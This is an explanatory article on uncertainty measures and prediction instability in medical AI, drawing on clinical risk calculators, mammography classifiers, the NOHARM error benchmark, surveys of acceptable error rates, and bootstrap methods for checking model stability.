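# Uncertainty metrics and prediction variability as a response to the fear of rare but serious AI errors in medicine

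## Medical AI predictions and the case for showing their uncertainty

An uncertainty metric in medical AI is a number reported with a model's prediction that indicates how far off the prediction could be. Related measures of prediction variability show how much the answer for one patient would change if developers rebuilt the model from other patients' records, or if a doctor asked it the same question twice. Researchers have proposed both in response to clinicians' and patients' worry that a system that is usually right will one day make a serious error with confidence. A serious error is a wrong or missing output that could lead to death, lasting injury or a missed urgent treatment if somebody acted on it.

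Most clinical prediction models give only a point estimate, a single number or label with no indication of how far it could be off. Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*, argue that models should also report the uncertainty of their estimates. Whether this would make patients safer is a separate question, and the answer may depend on the kind of tool.

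### Three kinds of tool

British family doctors widely use QRISK3, a calculator that estimates a person's chance of a heart attack or stroke in the next ten years. The user of the online version enters items such as blood pressure, cholesterol ratio, body mass index and steroid use, and gets back a single approximate percentage. NICE, which writes clinical guidance for England, recommends QRISK3 for people aged 25 to 84 who do not already have heart disease, and doctors use the result to decide on lifestyle advice or drug treatment. NICE also warns that risk tools may underestimate risk in certain groups.

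CRASH, a risk calculator for patients with a traumatic brain injury, shows an uncertainty interval, which is a range of plausible values for the patient's risk. For a hypothetical 54-year-old in Riley and colleagues' article, it gives a 59% risk of death or severe disability at six months, with an interval of 47.7% to 69.3%. IMPACT, another calculator for the same injury, shows no interval.

Transpara is an image classifier that scores screening mammograms from 1 to 10, where 10 marks the highest suspicion of cancer. In MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial of AI-supported breast screening, the score determined whether one radiologist read an examination (scores 1 to 9) or two did (score 10). The score measures suspicion of cancer, which is easily confused with the uncertainty of the prediction. A score of 1 means low suspicion, but it does not show whether the developers had enough similar images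 to make that assessment reliable.

OpenEvidence is a language model tool that answers clinicians' questions in prose, with citations to the medical literature. According to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*, its monthly users in the United States rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026, and 51.9% of queries concerned clinical decisions. A prose answer has no single number to put an uncertainty range around, and any part of it can be wrong. In UW School of Pharmacy's *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (2026), Jessica Bergsbaken of the University of Wisconsin–Madison describes two mistakes that she and her colleagues found: a dangerously high dose of a heart medicine, and a summary of research that did not apply to a question about managing miscarriage.

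### What an average score leaves out

Developers of risk models and image classifiers commonly report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUC. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, with a tie counting as half. It is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect separation. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, a retrospective study of two versions of Transpara, reports an AUC of 0.928, so in about 93 of every 100 pairs of one woman with cancer and one without, the woman with cancer had the higher score.

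A classifier can have a good overall AUC and still fail completely on a small group of patients. Suppose it ranks 95% of cancers with an AUC of 0.97 but places the other 5% below every healthy patient. Its overall AUC is 0.95 × 0.97 + 0.05 × 0, or about 0.92. A second classifier that is slightly unreliable for every patient could have the same AUC, but it would be much better for patients whose cancers belong to that 5%.

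The Transpara results show a milder version of the same pattern. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of screen-detected cancers but to only 44.5% of interval cancers, which are found between screening rounds. Some of those low scores were probably unavoidable. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists reviewed the earlier images of 46 interval cancers, 19 of which had AI scores in the low-risk range of 1 to 7. Even knowing that cancer had followed, the radiologists classed the earlier images as negative for 12 of the 19. The other seven had at least a minimal sign.

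Accuracy reveals even less when the disease is rare. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports a detection rate of 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support in MASAI's interim analysis. If those were the only cancers, software that labelled every mammogram normal would be right for about 994 women in 1,000 while missing every cancer.

A model that performs well on average can still be unreliable for an individual patient, even when it has no obvious blind spot. For *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025) trained tens of thousands of ovarian cancer models, varying the modelling method, the handling of the data, the source hospital and the sample of patients, and applied them all to the same 100 women. The mean AUC stayed at 0.92 to 0.93. But even with 10,000 patients in each training set, the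 middle 95% of the risk estimates for a single woman spanned 0.39 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Models with similar AUCs can therefore lead to different decisions about whether the same woman needs surgery.

Average performance is still useful. Barreñada and colleagues themselves hold that benefit across a population is enough to justify using a model, and a hospital needs the average to choose between two products. A doctor treating one patient also needs to know how uncertain the prediction is for that patient.

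### Two patients with a 30% risk

Two hypothetical patients each have a predicted 30% risk of dying within five years. The first prediction comes from a model whose training data included 40,000 people very like the patient, 12,000 of whom died, while the second comes from a model that had data on only 20 such people, six of whom died.

Aleatoric uncertainty is the uncertainty that remains even with a perfect model, because patients with the same recorded data can have different outcomes. If 30% is the correct risk of death for both patients, their aleatoric uncertainty is the same. About 30 of every 100 people like them will die, and nobody can tell in advance which 30. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's limited data or design, and more or better data could reduce it. The first patient's prediction has very little uncertainty from lack of data, while the second patient's has a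 great deal.

Thomassen, le Cessie and colleagues (2023), in *Effective sample size*, turned this contrast into a measure. They equate the variance of a model's prediction with the variance of a simple average over *n* similar patients, and solve for *n*. For a predicted risk *p* with variance Var(*p*), the effective sample size is

*n* = *p*(1 − *p*) / Var(*p*).

When *p* is 0.3, an effective sample size of 40,000 gives a standard error of 0.002 and a 95% interval of roughly 29.6% to 30.4%. An effective sample size of 20 gives a standard error of 0.10 and an interval of roughly 10% to 50%. If the doctor treats patients whose predicted probability is above 20%, the first patient clearly qualifies, but the second patient's prediction might well fall below that threshold with a better model.

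The measure assumes that the model has the right form, so it captures only the uncertainty that comes from a finite sample. Barreñada and colleagues found that the choice of model and differences between hospitals contributed much more uncertainty, which larger samples barely reduced. They also point out that a person belongs to many subgroups, each with its own risk. Which uncertainty counts as irreducible therefore depends on what the doctor has measured. For example, a blood test not yet ordered might change the first patient's risk from 30% to 5% or to 80%.

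Hekler and Buettner (2026), in *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI*, argue that aleatoric uncertainty calls for managing a risk that will not go away, whereas epistemic uncertainty calls for more data, an expert's opinion or no automated decision. They add that most clinical AI systems merge the two into one confidence score. Both patients' displays would then read "70% likely to survive", and the doctor could not tell that the second patient needs a closer look.

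Calibration does not solve this problem because it is a property of groups, though people often cite it as evidence that a model's probabilities deserve trust. A model is calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 20% of the patients given a 20% risk have the outcome. A model that gave everyone in a clinic the clinic's average risk would be calibrated but would not help tell one patient from another. Calibration is still necessary because, as Riley and colleagues note, an uncertainty distribution around poorly calibrated predictions is not helpful.

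### The argument in four premises

Riley and colleagues give several reasons for reporting uncertainty. Wide intervals can show a regulator that a model is based on too few patients, or that its predictions are unreliable for a minority group. These reasons could hold even if reporting uncertainty never helped a doctor catch an additional mistake. The claim that displaying uncertainty protects individual patients is harder to support, because it requires the doctor to see the figure and act on it.

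Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice when one's own judgement or the evidence should have overruled it. Appropriate reliance means following the AI when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong, so a doctor who distrusts every output avoids automation bias but still doesn't rely on the AI appropriately. Overruling the AI is hardest on unfamiliar topics, which clinicians often use these tools to look up. TechTarget's *AI-based clinical intelligence is all the rage. But who is using it?* reports that about 70% of surgeons' queries to OpenEvidence were about non-surgical topics.

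The safety argument for showing uncertainty then runs as follows.

1. Serious errors are too rare to show in average performance.
2. The uncertainty measure is high on the cases where they occur.
3. Clinicians who see the measure take more care on those cases and do no worse on the rest.
4. The extra care catches the error.

If all four premises hold, showing the measure prevents harm. Premise 1 is the reason to show it, and arithmetic supports that premise. If a system makes a serious error once in 1,000 cases, a test on 500 independent cases has about a 61% chance of containing no serious errors. The argument fails if premise 2, 3 or 4 is false.

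Premise 2 is a claim about where errors fall on the uncertainty measure. A wrong output with low measured uncertainty is a confident error, and displaying the measure will not warn anyone about it. How often this happens depends partly on what the measure tracks. In July, OpenEvidence (2026) announced a grade that appears on every answer and rates the quality of the published evidence behind it. The company says explicitly that it grades the evidence, not the answer. *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a systematic review of 11 evaluations, lists errors of interpretation despite accurate citations among the tool's limitations. An excellent trial that does not apply to the patient could earn a high grade and still mislead the doctor.

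Premise 3 has a second half that is easy to overlook. A display of low uncertainty may reassure clinicians who would otherwise have checked. Let *f* be the share of serious errors with high uncertainty, *a* the share of those that clinicians catch, *b* the share they catch among the remaining errors, and *c* the share they would catch with no display at all. The display reduces missed errors only if

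*f* × *a* + (1 − *f*) × *b* > *c*.

Displaying an uncertainty measure can do net harm even if the measure has some real ability to find errors, as an example with invented figures shows. Without the display, clinicians catch 50 of 100 serious errors. With it, they catch 80% of the errors marked with high uncertainty but only 25% of the rest, because the lack of a warning reassures them. If uncertainty is high for 60 of the 100 errors, clinicians catch 48 + 10 = 58, so the display helps. If it is high for only 40, they catch 32 + 15 = 47, which is fewer than without the display. This calculation also leaves out the effects of high uncertainty on correct predictions, which takes up clinicians' time and may lead to unnecessary tests.

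Premise 4 depends on whether there is anything for a careful clinician to find. A pharmacist who doubts a dose can check it in another reference within a minute, which is roughly what Bergsbaken means by using AI tools alongside other resources. A radiologist who looks again at a mammogram with no visible sign of cancer will probably still see nothing, so a warning there helps only if it leads to a different test.

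If all four premises hold, showing uncertainty would reduce harm, which is a different aim from reducing fear. Hekler and Buettner similarly distinguish trust, the confidence people place in a system, from trustworthiness, the properties that make it deserve that confidence. A display can change trust without changing trustworthiness. *Before the Clinic* (Bakumenko, Masino and Hoelscher, 2025) cites interviews in which clinicians treated a certainty score as a kind of explanation of the output, and an explanation can be reassuring whether or not the score is high on the right cases. Riley and colleagues acknowledge concerns that talk of uncertainty may make patients more anxious and less trusting of their doctors, which could happen even with a display that helps catch errors. Surveys of trust therefore cannot settle premises 2 to 4, which require a count of the serious errors that clinicians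 catch and miss with and without the display.

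## What clinicians and patients fear, and how often serious errors occur

Worries about medical AI usually combine three fears: that the AI will make mistakes, that it will make them confidently and nobody will notice, and that a rare mistake will be grave. These fears call for different remedies. A more accurate model makes fewer mistakes, and keeping AI to low-stakes tasks limits the harm from each one. An uncertainty measure mainly addresses the fear of confident, unnoticed mistakes, because it is meant to help doctors identify which outputs to doubt. It does not itself make mistakes less frequent or less harmful.

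An AI error can cause alarm even when little is at stake. On the first day that a Copenhagen hospital used an AI system to diagnose osteoarthritis from knee X-rays, the system misclassified the first patient. In *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?*, Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues (2023) recall that their team was surprised by its own scepticism, even though it had spent almost a year planning the workflow and a wrong diagnosis of knee osteoarthritis is not life-threatening.

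### Errors that look like correct answers

*Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan* (Abu Assab, Al Bahar and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 22 doctors, nurses, pharmacists and other health professionals at eight institutions. Seventeen of them raised the worry that an AI would present a wrong conclusion with apparent certainty. A consultant surgeon compared this with junior doctors' mistakes, which colleagues can usually detect from a question not asked, an examination not done or a hesitant voice. A wrong answer from an AI may carry no such sign, and a junior doctor may not feel able to question it.

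Some junior doctors saw the same tool as reassuring. A second-year emergency physician said that a prompt to consider pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, would be like having "a silent supervisor". Junior doctors may be the most reassured by AI and also the least able to spot its mistakes.

The pharmacists in Jordan described a harder case, in which many of their patients take herbal remedies but do not mention them because they do not think of them as medicine. An AI that checks the recorded drugs for interactions will find nothing wrong, and the doctor may take the clean result as clearance to prescribe. An uncertainty measure might not help, since the model would compute it from the same incomplete record.

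*Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* (Koshmanova, Kirkove and colleagues, 2026), a Belgian study, quotes a radiologist with a similar complaint: "The software will never say that it doesn't know." Physicians in the study saw AI as most valuable in the "gray zones" of diagnosis, where the scan is ambiguous, but also trusted it least there. Software is often designed this way, but it doesn't have to be. The CRASH calculator for brain injury already shows an interval, and a developer can program a model to give no answer when its uncertainty is high.

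These interviews show what worries health professionals, but they don't measure how often confident errors happen. The researchers in Jordan chose a varied group of participants and asked them directly about accuracy. They also note that many participants were talking about AI they expected to see in the future.

Of 51 Belgian men with prostate cancer who completed a questionnaire, 28 were unsure about or did not want AI in their own diagnosis. Those 28 rated their concerns from 0 to 10, and about half gave 7 or more to losing human contact (52%) and to accountability for errors (48%). Inaccurate diagnosis more often got a mid-range score. In interviews, patients were more willing to accept a physician's mistake than an AI's, and they stressed that a physician is an identifiable person who can explain what happened and take responsibility. A more informative display would not preserve human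 contact or establish who is accountable for errors.

### Errors with grave consequences

Clinicians trust AI less when patients are sicker. *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* (Darla, Miltz and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 57 clinicians, most of them from intensive care units and emergency departments in one American health system. For stable patients on a ward, 75% said they would trust an AI recommendation, compared with 47% for deteriorating patients and 44% for the critically ill. Strong distrust rose from 2% to 12%. This fits a fear of grave consequences, but critically ill patients are also harder to predict, so the clinicians may have expected more errors as well as worse ones.

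Comfort with AI also depends on its task. One participant in Jordan was comfortable with an AI that flags an abnormal heart tracing but "deeply uncomfortable" with one that chooses a drug, because a prescription ends the discussion that a flag would start.

Serious errors can also be common. An infectious disease specialist told Abu Assab and colleagues that bacteria in Jordan resist different antibiotics from those in the United States, so an AI trained on American prescribing data could recommend the wrong ones. That mistake would recur across many patients. A test on local patients could reveal it before anyone used the tool, but the same test would probably miss a one-in-10,000 failure.

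### How much error people will accept

The best survey of tolerated error is *Acceptable accuracy for medical AI* (Arvidsson, Widén and colleagues, 2026). Its questionnaire went by post in 2025 to random samples of 500 physicians and 500 members of the public in Sweden, of whom 45% and 31% responded. Respondents read descriptions of three tasks and how well humans perform each one, then stated how many cases an AI should be allowed to miss or refer unnecessarily. In one task, a nurse decides which patients with chest pain to refer as emergencies.

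| Chest pain task | Nurse | AI standard set by physicians | AI standard set by the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referred, of 100 true emergencies | 84 | 95 | 100 |
| Referred unnecessarily, of 100 other patients | 66 | 50 | 50 |

Both groups also wanted the AI to do better than humans at the other two tasks, which were assessing sore throats and detecting heart attacks on an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity.

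An AI can avoid missing any serious disease by saying that everyone is sick, as Rasmus Arvidsson remarks in University of Gothenburg's *AI must outperform physicians*. The public also wanted fewer false alarms, which makes the demand much harder to meet. *External validation of an artificial intelligence–based ECG algorithm* reports a test of an AI model on 5,031 patients with a suspected heart attack. At the threshold for ruling out a heart attack, the model detected 97.6% of cases. It cleared only 706 patients, 23 of whom were having a heart attack. The reported figures imply that it cleared about 17% of the patients who were not having one, whereas the Swedish respondents wanted 50% to be cleared in their chest pain task.

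The Danish evidence is weaker. After the misclassified knee, Lenskjold and colleagues asked staff at a morning conference in their radiology department, including secretaries and administrators, what error rate they would accept from human readers reporting on knee osteoarthritis, and then what rate they would accept from AI. The 44 answers averaged 11.3% for humans and 6.8% for AI. The researchers excluded a 45th person as an outlier, who would have accepted 30% for humans and 80% for AI. Including that person would change the averages to about 11.7% and 8.4%, and a rough calculation from the published figures suggests that the difference would no longer be statistically significant (*p* of about 0.07).

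The error limit for humans is in line with what readers of knee X-rays achieve, but the department's 6.8% limit for AI is well below that. In earlier research, the same AI had an error rate of 13% and human readers had rates of 10% to 14%, both measured against experts, so the human readers would also have exceeded the limit for AI.

Other groups also disagree about how accurate AI must be. In *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology*, a survey of Australian dermatologists, 30.3% said that an AI's error rate must match that of the best-performing dermatologist. *Stakeholder perspectives towards diagnostic artificial intelligence*, a synthesis of interview studies, reports that some people wanted AI to work "flawlessly", while researchers were suspicious of any system that seemed very accurate.

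### Whether a stricter standard is reasonable

One argument for holding AI to a stricter standard is that its errors may be harder to notice, and uncaught errors are the ones that harm patients. Suppose colleagues catch half of a junior doctor's mistakes but only a quarter of an AI's. The AI would then have to make a third fewer mistakes than the doctor for the same number to go uncaught. If the surgeon in Jordan is right that AI errors are harder to detect, an AI that is only as accurate as a doctor would be less safe.

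Another reason to fear AI errors is that they can be repeated. Lenskjold and colleagues point out that approved medical AI is usually locked, so it always gives the same result for the same X-ray and cannot learn from its mistakes. A blind spot in a widely sold product affects patients at every hospital that uses it, not just those in one department, as a radiologist's would.

The main objection is that a stricter standard can leave patients with worse care. An AI that referred 90 of every 100 chest pain emergencies, with no more unnecessary referrals than the nurse, would fail both Swedish standards. But a clinic that rejected it and kept relying on the nurse would miss 16 emergencies in every 100 instead of 10. Human performance can also be poorer than people assume. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* reports that radiologists detect between 53.6%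 and 95.5% of abnormalities on chest X-rays, depending on their experience and the disease. AI averaged 97.8% across the studies the paper reviews, though these figures do not come from comparing the two on the same images.

A less accurate AI can also be worth using if the alternative is a long wait. *Acceptable accuracy for medical AI* notes in its introduction that even modest accuracy can add value by easing workload and expanding access to care. Lenskjold and colleagues conclude that AI need not have a lower error rate than humans if it meets a reasonable standard and supports understaffed departments.

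A stricter standard makes most sense when the AI acts alone or when the clinician has no practical way to check it. The Copenhagen system was close to acting alone, because it sorted patients without immediate supervision, although a specialist read every X-ray later. A stricter standard is harder to defend when a clinician assesses the patient independently anyway, or when the patient would otherwise get no assessment. An uncertainty measure that helped clinicians catch AI errors would also weaken the case for requiring the AI to make fewer errors.

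### What clinicians ask to be told

Clinicians do not necessarily ask for uncertainty measures. In *Understanding Clinicians' Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Mingels, Piehl and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands about what users should know about a model. The AI experts, not the clinicians, asked for an uncertainty band around the prediction, so that a doctor could see when the model was handling an unusual case.

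The clinicians wanted to know where the patients in the training data came from, how many there were and whom the developers had left out. One wondered whether a model trained only on patients at one stage of a disease would still work for a patient at another stage. The clinicians also wanted performance figures tied to a decision. One explained that a model with an AUC of 0.88 may still be poor if its balance of missed cases and false alarms is wrong for the question being asked. Several wanted to know when a result was "good enough" to act on.

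The two requests overlap. A clinician who asks whether the training data included people like this patient is asking about epistemic uncertainty, the part that comes from the model's limited data or design. Thomassen and colleagues' effective sample size is a numerical answer to almost the same question. A doctor can compare a description of the training population with facts about the patient that the model never received, but usually has to do so in a short appointment. Several of the clinicians admitted that they or their colleagues would not have time to read such material.

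Some clinicians run informal checks. *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI* (Mingels, Piehl and colleagues, 2026), a second analysis of the same interviews, describes a doctor who would enter an age of 70 for an unusually fit 80-year-old to see how the predicted response to treatment changed. This shows how strongly the prediction depends on age, but not whether the model is reliable for either age. Clinicians in these interviews often worried that the output might be wrong, but most said they lacked the expertise or resources to assess the system themselves and had to trust its developers and their own institution.

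The study is small, and all the clinicians worked in specialist centres. Mingels and colleagues add that many seemed to lack an in-depth understanding of AI, which may have made it harder for them to say what they needed. The clinicians did not ask for an uncertainty band, but given these limits, this is weak evidence that they would not use one. Patient groups consulted by Riley and colleagues generally wanted to know the uncertainty of predictions about themselves.

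Any such number needs to be linked to an action. *A qualitative interview study investigating patient, health professional, and developer perspectives* describes a tool that recommended a mental health referral when the predicted risk of postpartum depression was above 30%. Patients struggled to understand what the risk meant in practice and the reason for the threshold. A range of 20% to 40% around such a prediction would also raise the question of whether to refer the patient, because it includes risks on both sides of the threshold.

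### How often language models make potentially severe errors

Surveys of fear need to be compared with measured error rates. For language models, the most detailed figures come from NOHARM, a benchmark built to measure potential harm instead of medical knowledge. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) introduced the benchmark, and the figures here are from the 2026 version.

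The benchmark uses 100 cases in ten specialties, based on questions that primary care doctors at Stanford had sent to specialists electronically. For each case, the researchers listed plausible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, for a total of 4,249. Three physicians rated every action on a scale from 1 (doing it could cause severe harm) to 9 (leaving it out could cause severe harm). An error counts as severe only if all three physicians agreed that it was. A language model compares each AI system's advice with the list, and its agreement with physicians was about as high as the physicians' agreement with one another.

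In one case, a woman with advanced melanoma had a dangerous reaction to an infusion of nivolumab, a cancer drug, and wanted to continue treatment. A stronger answer advised cancelling the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. A weaker answer advised going ahead with a slower infusion and preventive medicines. The weaker answer is an error of commission, in which the system recommends something harmful, rather than an error of omission, in which it leaves out something the patient needs.

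The main analysis covers 20 language models and four clinical AI tools that search medical sources before answering. Potentially severe errors occurred in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases across these systems, and the clinical tools had the lowest rates. Wu and colleagues also scored a hypothetical doctor who did nothing in every case, and found that this could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases. Even the worst system did better than inaction, but its rate was still two-thirds as high.

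Some of these errors are common. A rate of 2.9% is about one case in 34, and 24.6% about one in four. The first premise of the safety argument, that serious errors are too rare to show in average performance, is wrong for errors this common. A test on 100 cases will probably reveal them if someone scores the answers for severity. Many earlier tests of medical AI used exam questions or edited cases and measured knowledge or diagnostic reasoning, so they could miss such errors however often they occurred.

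Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. They are a problem for uncertainty displays because a missing recommendation has no sentence to attach a low confidence score to. A doctor might see five sound recommendations, each correctly marked as reliable, and not notice that the sixth and most urgent one is missing.

### From potential harm to actual harm

NOHARM scores errors on the assumption that a doctor follows the advice exactly and adds nothing to it. In practice, the doctor may order a test that the advice omitted, or a colleague may notice the omission at the next visit, so a severe error on NOHARM would not necessarily injure a patient. Wu and colleagues warn against reading the figures as real-world event rates.

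The choice of cases and the scoring also affect the error rates. The researchers chose clinically significant cases, and doctors had found the original questions hard enough to send to a specialist, so routine care might produce fewer errors. The automatic scoring is strict and often counts an action as omitted if the answer implies it without stating it. On the other hand, a severe rating must be unanimous, so an error that only two of the three physicians considered severe counts as moderate.

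A randomised study in the same paper is closer to practice. Each of 101 generalist physicians wrote management plans for six cases: two with conventional resources, two with access to the language model GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they liked. The researchers scored the plans on how many of the recommended actions were appropriate and how many appropriate actions they included, weighting severe errors 24 times as heavily as mild ones. Physicians scored higher with access to AI, but still lower than leading models alone.

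One reason was that many appropriate recommendations in the AI's replies never reached the physicians' plans. When physicians used the AI, they sent it an average of only 1.8 messages per case. If they had adopted all of its recommendations, their plans would have scored higher than both the plans they wrote and the AI's own. Unwarranted doubt can therefore make plans worse, which matters for any display intended to make doctors more doubtful. The calculation covers only one model and one set of cases, so it does not show that doctors should accept everything an AI recommends. The study also does not show how many severe AI errors the physicians caught, because its main result is a combined score for the whole plan.

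### Why testing misses the rarest errors

Errors that occur in one case in 1,000 or 10,000 are a different problem from the errors NOHARM counts. Wu and colleagues note that expert review of a sample of answers cannot systematically detect rare but severe failures. A short calculation, the rule of three, shows why.

Suppose the true rate of serious errors is *p*, and a hospital tests the system on *n* independent cases. The probability of seeing no serious error is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean test, set this probability to 5%:

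(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

If a test of 3,000 cases finds no serious errors, the upper 95% confidence limit on the rate of serious errors is about 1 in 1,000. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but the test cannot show that. A hospital group that used the system for 100,000 patients a year could still have about 100 serious errors annually. Lowering the limit to 1 in 10,000 would require 30,000 cases without a serious error, and someone able to recognise such an error would have to check every case.

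For missed diagnoses, *n* is the number of patients who have the disease. In breast screening with about six cancers per 1,000 women, 3,000 mammograms contain about 18 cancers. Software that found all 18 could still miss about 15% of cancers in the long run. For the same reason, no test could confirm that an AI meets the Swedish public's demand that it miss no emergencies. Even 3,000 emergencies without a miss would show only that the AI probably misses fewer than 1 in 1,000.

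The rule also assumes that the cases are independent, but test sets often contain groups of similar cases. Of NOHARM's 1,100 tasks, 1,000 are altered versions of the original 100 cases. Wu and colleagues report a correlation of 0.5 to 0.85 between results on versions of the same case. With 11 versions per case and a correlation of *r*, the tasks are equivalent to 1,100 / (1 + 10*r*) independent cases, or about 116 to 183. If severe errors cluster to the same degree, a system that made no severe errors on all 1,100 tasks could still make one in roughly 2% of similar cases.

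## How much one patient's predicted risk changes when the model is rebuilt

A test on a few thousand patients cannot reveal the rarest errors, but developers can check how much each patient's prediction depends on which people happened to be in the training data. Prediction stability is how little a patient's prediction changes when developers rebuild the model on another sample of the same size from the same population. If a hospital's records had covered different patients, the same developers using the same methods would have produced a different model, which might have given a patient a different risk. Riley, Pate and colleagues (2023), in *Clinical prediction models and the multiverse of madness*, call the models that could have resulted a "multiverse". A doctor uses only one of them and usually cannot tell how much the others' predictions would differ.

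### Four levels of stability

In *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods*, Riley and Collins (2023) distinguish four levels of stability, from the population average down to the individual. They illustrate these levels with a simulation in which they know everyone's true risk.

In the simulated population, half the people have the outcome, and a single predictor determines each person's risk. Riley and Collins added ten noise variables, drew 100 people at random and built a model from all eleven variables. They used the lasso, a form of regression that shrinks the predictors' weights and drops predictors that seem to contribute little. They applied the model to 100,000 other people, and repeated the process until they had 1,000 models.

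| Level | What should stay the same | Result with 100 people in each training sample |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Mean | The average predicted risk | 0.42 to 0.58 in the middle 95% of models |
| 2. Distribution | The mix of low and high risks | Noticeably different shapes from one model to another |
| 3. Subgroup | The average risk in one group, here people with low values of the real predictor | Mostly 0.1 to 0.3 |
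| 4. Individual | One person's risk | 0.14 to 0.85 for a person whose true risk was about 0.5 |

The person in the last row would have looked fairly safe under one model and in serious danger under another, even though their data were the same. The two figures are the lowest and highest of 1,000 estimates, so two models would usually differ by less.

A sample large enough to estimate the average risk precisely can still be too small to give stable predictions for individuals. To estimate an overall risk of 0.5 to within 0.05, a study needs 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.05² people, or about 385. Riley and Collins found that models built from samples of that size had fairly stable calibration, but their predictions for individuals still varied widely. Even with 5,000 people, estimates for someone with a true risk of 0.5 could be about 0.1 too high or too low.

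Predicted risks near the middle of the scale vary most, partly because of how a logistic model calculates them. The model adds up a patient's weighted predictors to get a score, then converts the score into a risk *p*. A small change in the score changes the risk by *p*(1 − *p*) times as much. This multiplier is 0.25 at a risk of 0.5 and 0.09 at a risk of 0.1, so the same small change in the score changes the first risk nearly three times as much as the second.

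### Rebuilding the model with the bootstrap

Outside a simulation nobody knows the true risks, and developers cannot collect 1,000 new datasets. The bootstrap is a statistical method that uses the existing patients as a stand-in for the population. For a dataset of *N* patients, Riley and Collins recommend the following procedure:

1. Use the finished model to predict the risk of every patient in the dataset.
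2. Draw *N* patients at random from the dataset, putting each one back before the next draw. Some patients will appear several times and others not at all.
3. Build a new model from this sample, repeating every step that produced the original model.
4. Use the new model to predict the risk of every patient in the original dataset.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there are at least 200 new models.
6. For each patient, compare the new predictions with the original one.

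In a large dataset, each bootstrap sample contains about 63% of the original patients. The computer has to repeat every modelling step in each sample because any step can add variation. For example, if the developers used the data to choose their predictors, the computer must repeat that selection each time. Otherwise the bootstrap leaves out the variation from that choice and makes the model look more stable than it is.

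The mean absolute prediction error, or MAPE, summarises how far a patient's predictions move. If *p<sub>i</sub>* is the original prediction for patient *i*, *p<sub>bi</sub>* is the prediction from bootstrap model *b*, and *B* is the number of bootstrap models, then

MAPE<sub>*i*</sub> = (1/*B*) × Σ<sub>*b*</sub> |*p<sub>bi</sub>* − *p<sub>i</sub>*|.

Suppose a patient's original risk is 0.20 and five new models give 0.12, 0.18, 0.21, 0.30 and 0.34. The differences are 0.08, 0.02, 0.01, 0.10 and 0.14, and their mean, 0.07, is this patient's MAPE. The mean of this value over all patients is the model's average MAPE. Despite its name, MAPE measures distance from the original prediction, not from the truth.

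A prediction instability plot shows the same information for the whole dataset. It places each patient's original prediction on the horizontal axis and the rebuilt models' predictions for that patient on the vertical axis. The less stable the model is, the further the points spread above and below the diagonal.

The middle 95% of a patient's predictions from the rebuilt models form what Riley and Collins call a stability interval. They avoid the term "confidence interval" because it implies that the patient's true risk probably lies inside, and no model is close enough to the truth to justify that. In a 2025 article, Riley and colleagues call ranges made this way uncertainty intervals.

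Doctors often decide by whether a patient's risk is above or below a threshold, so Riley and Collins also define a classification instability index, the share of bootstrap models that put a patient on the other side of the threshold from the original model. With a threshold of 0.15, one of the five new models in the example gives a risk on the other side (0.12) and would change the decision, so the index is 0.2.

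### Heart attack models from 40,830 patients and from 500

Riley, Pate and colleagues applied the bootstrap to GUSTO-I, a dataset from a trial of heart attack treatments. Of its 40,830 patients, 2,851 died within 30 days. The researchers used the lasso to predict these deaths from eight variables, including age, sex and blood pressure. They then built a second model in the same way from 500 randomly chosen patients, 35 of whom died.

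| | 40,830 patients | 500 patients |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Average MAPE | 0.0028 | 0.023 |
| Largest MAPE for any patient | 0.027 | 0.14 |
| Range of new predictions for a patient with an original risk of 0.2 | 0.15 to 0.25 | About 0 to 0.8 |

The model from 500 patients had the slightly higher AUC, so a developer who looked only at AUC might have preferred it. Its AUC was fairly steady across the bootstrap models, mostly between 0.77 and 0.82, even though individual predictions varied greatly. The average MAPE was 0.023 and only 7% of the patients died, so the typical change in predicted risk was about a third of the average risk.

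Using the same data, Riley and colleagues showed that the 500-patient model gave one person a predicted risk of death of 0.24, with an uncertainty interval of about 0.08 to 0.58. A doctor who saw only the 0.24 could not tell that the data were compatible with both a fairly low risk and a very high one.

Changing a model's settings can also make its predictions more stable. Riley and Collins built models from 752 GUSTO-I patients, the minimum under their own sample size formula for seven predictors. With the lasso, the average MAPE was 0.019. With a random forest, a method that averages many decision trees, the software's default settings gave an average MAPE of 0.047, and new predictions for patients with an original risk of 0.1 ranged from 0 to 0.5. Limiting the depth of the trees lowered the average MAPE to 0.019 with the same 752 patients.

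Some common practices increase instability. When Riley and Collins set aside 300 of the 752 patients to recalibrate the random forest, the average MAPE rose from 0.019 to 0.045, mainly because fewer patients remained to train it.

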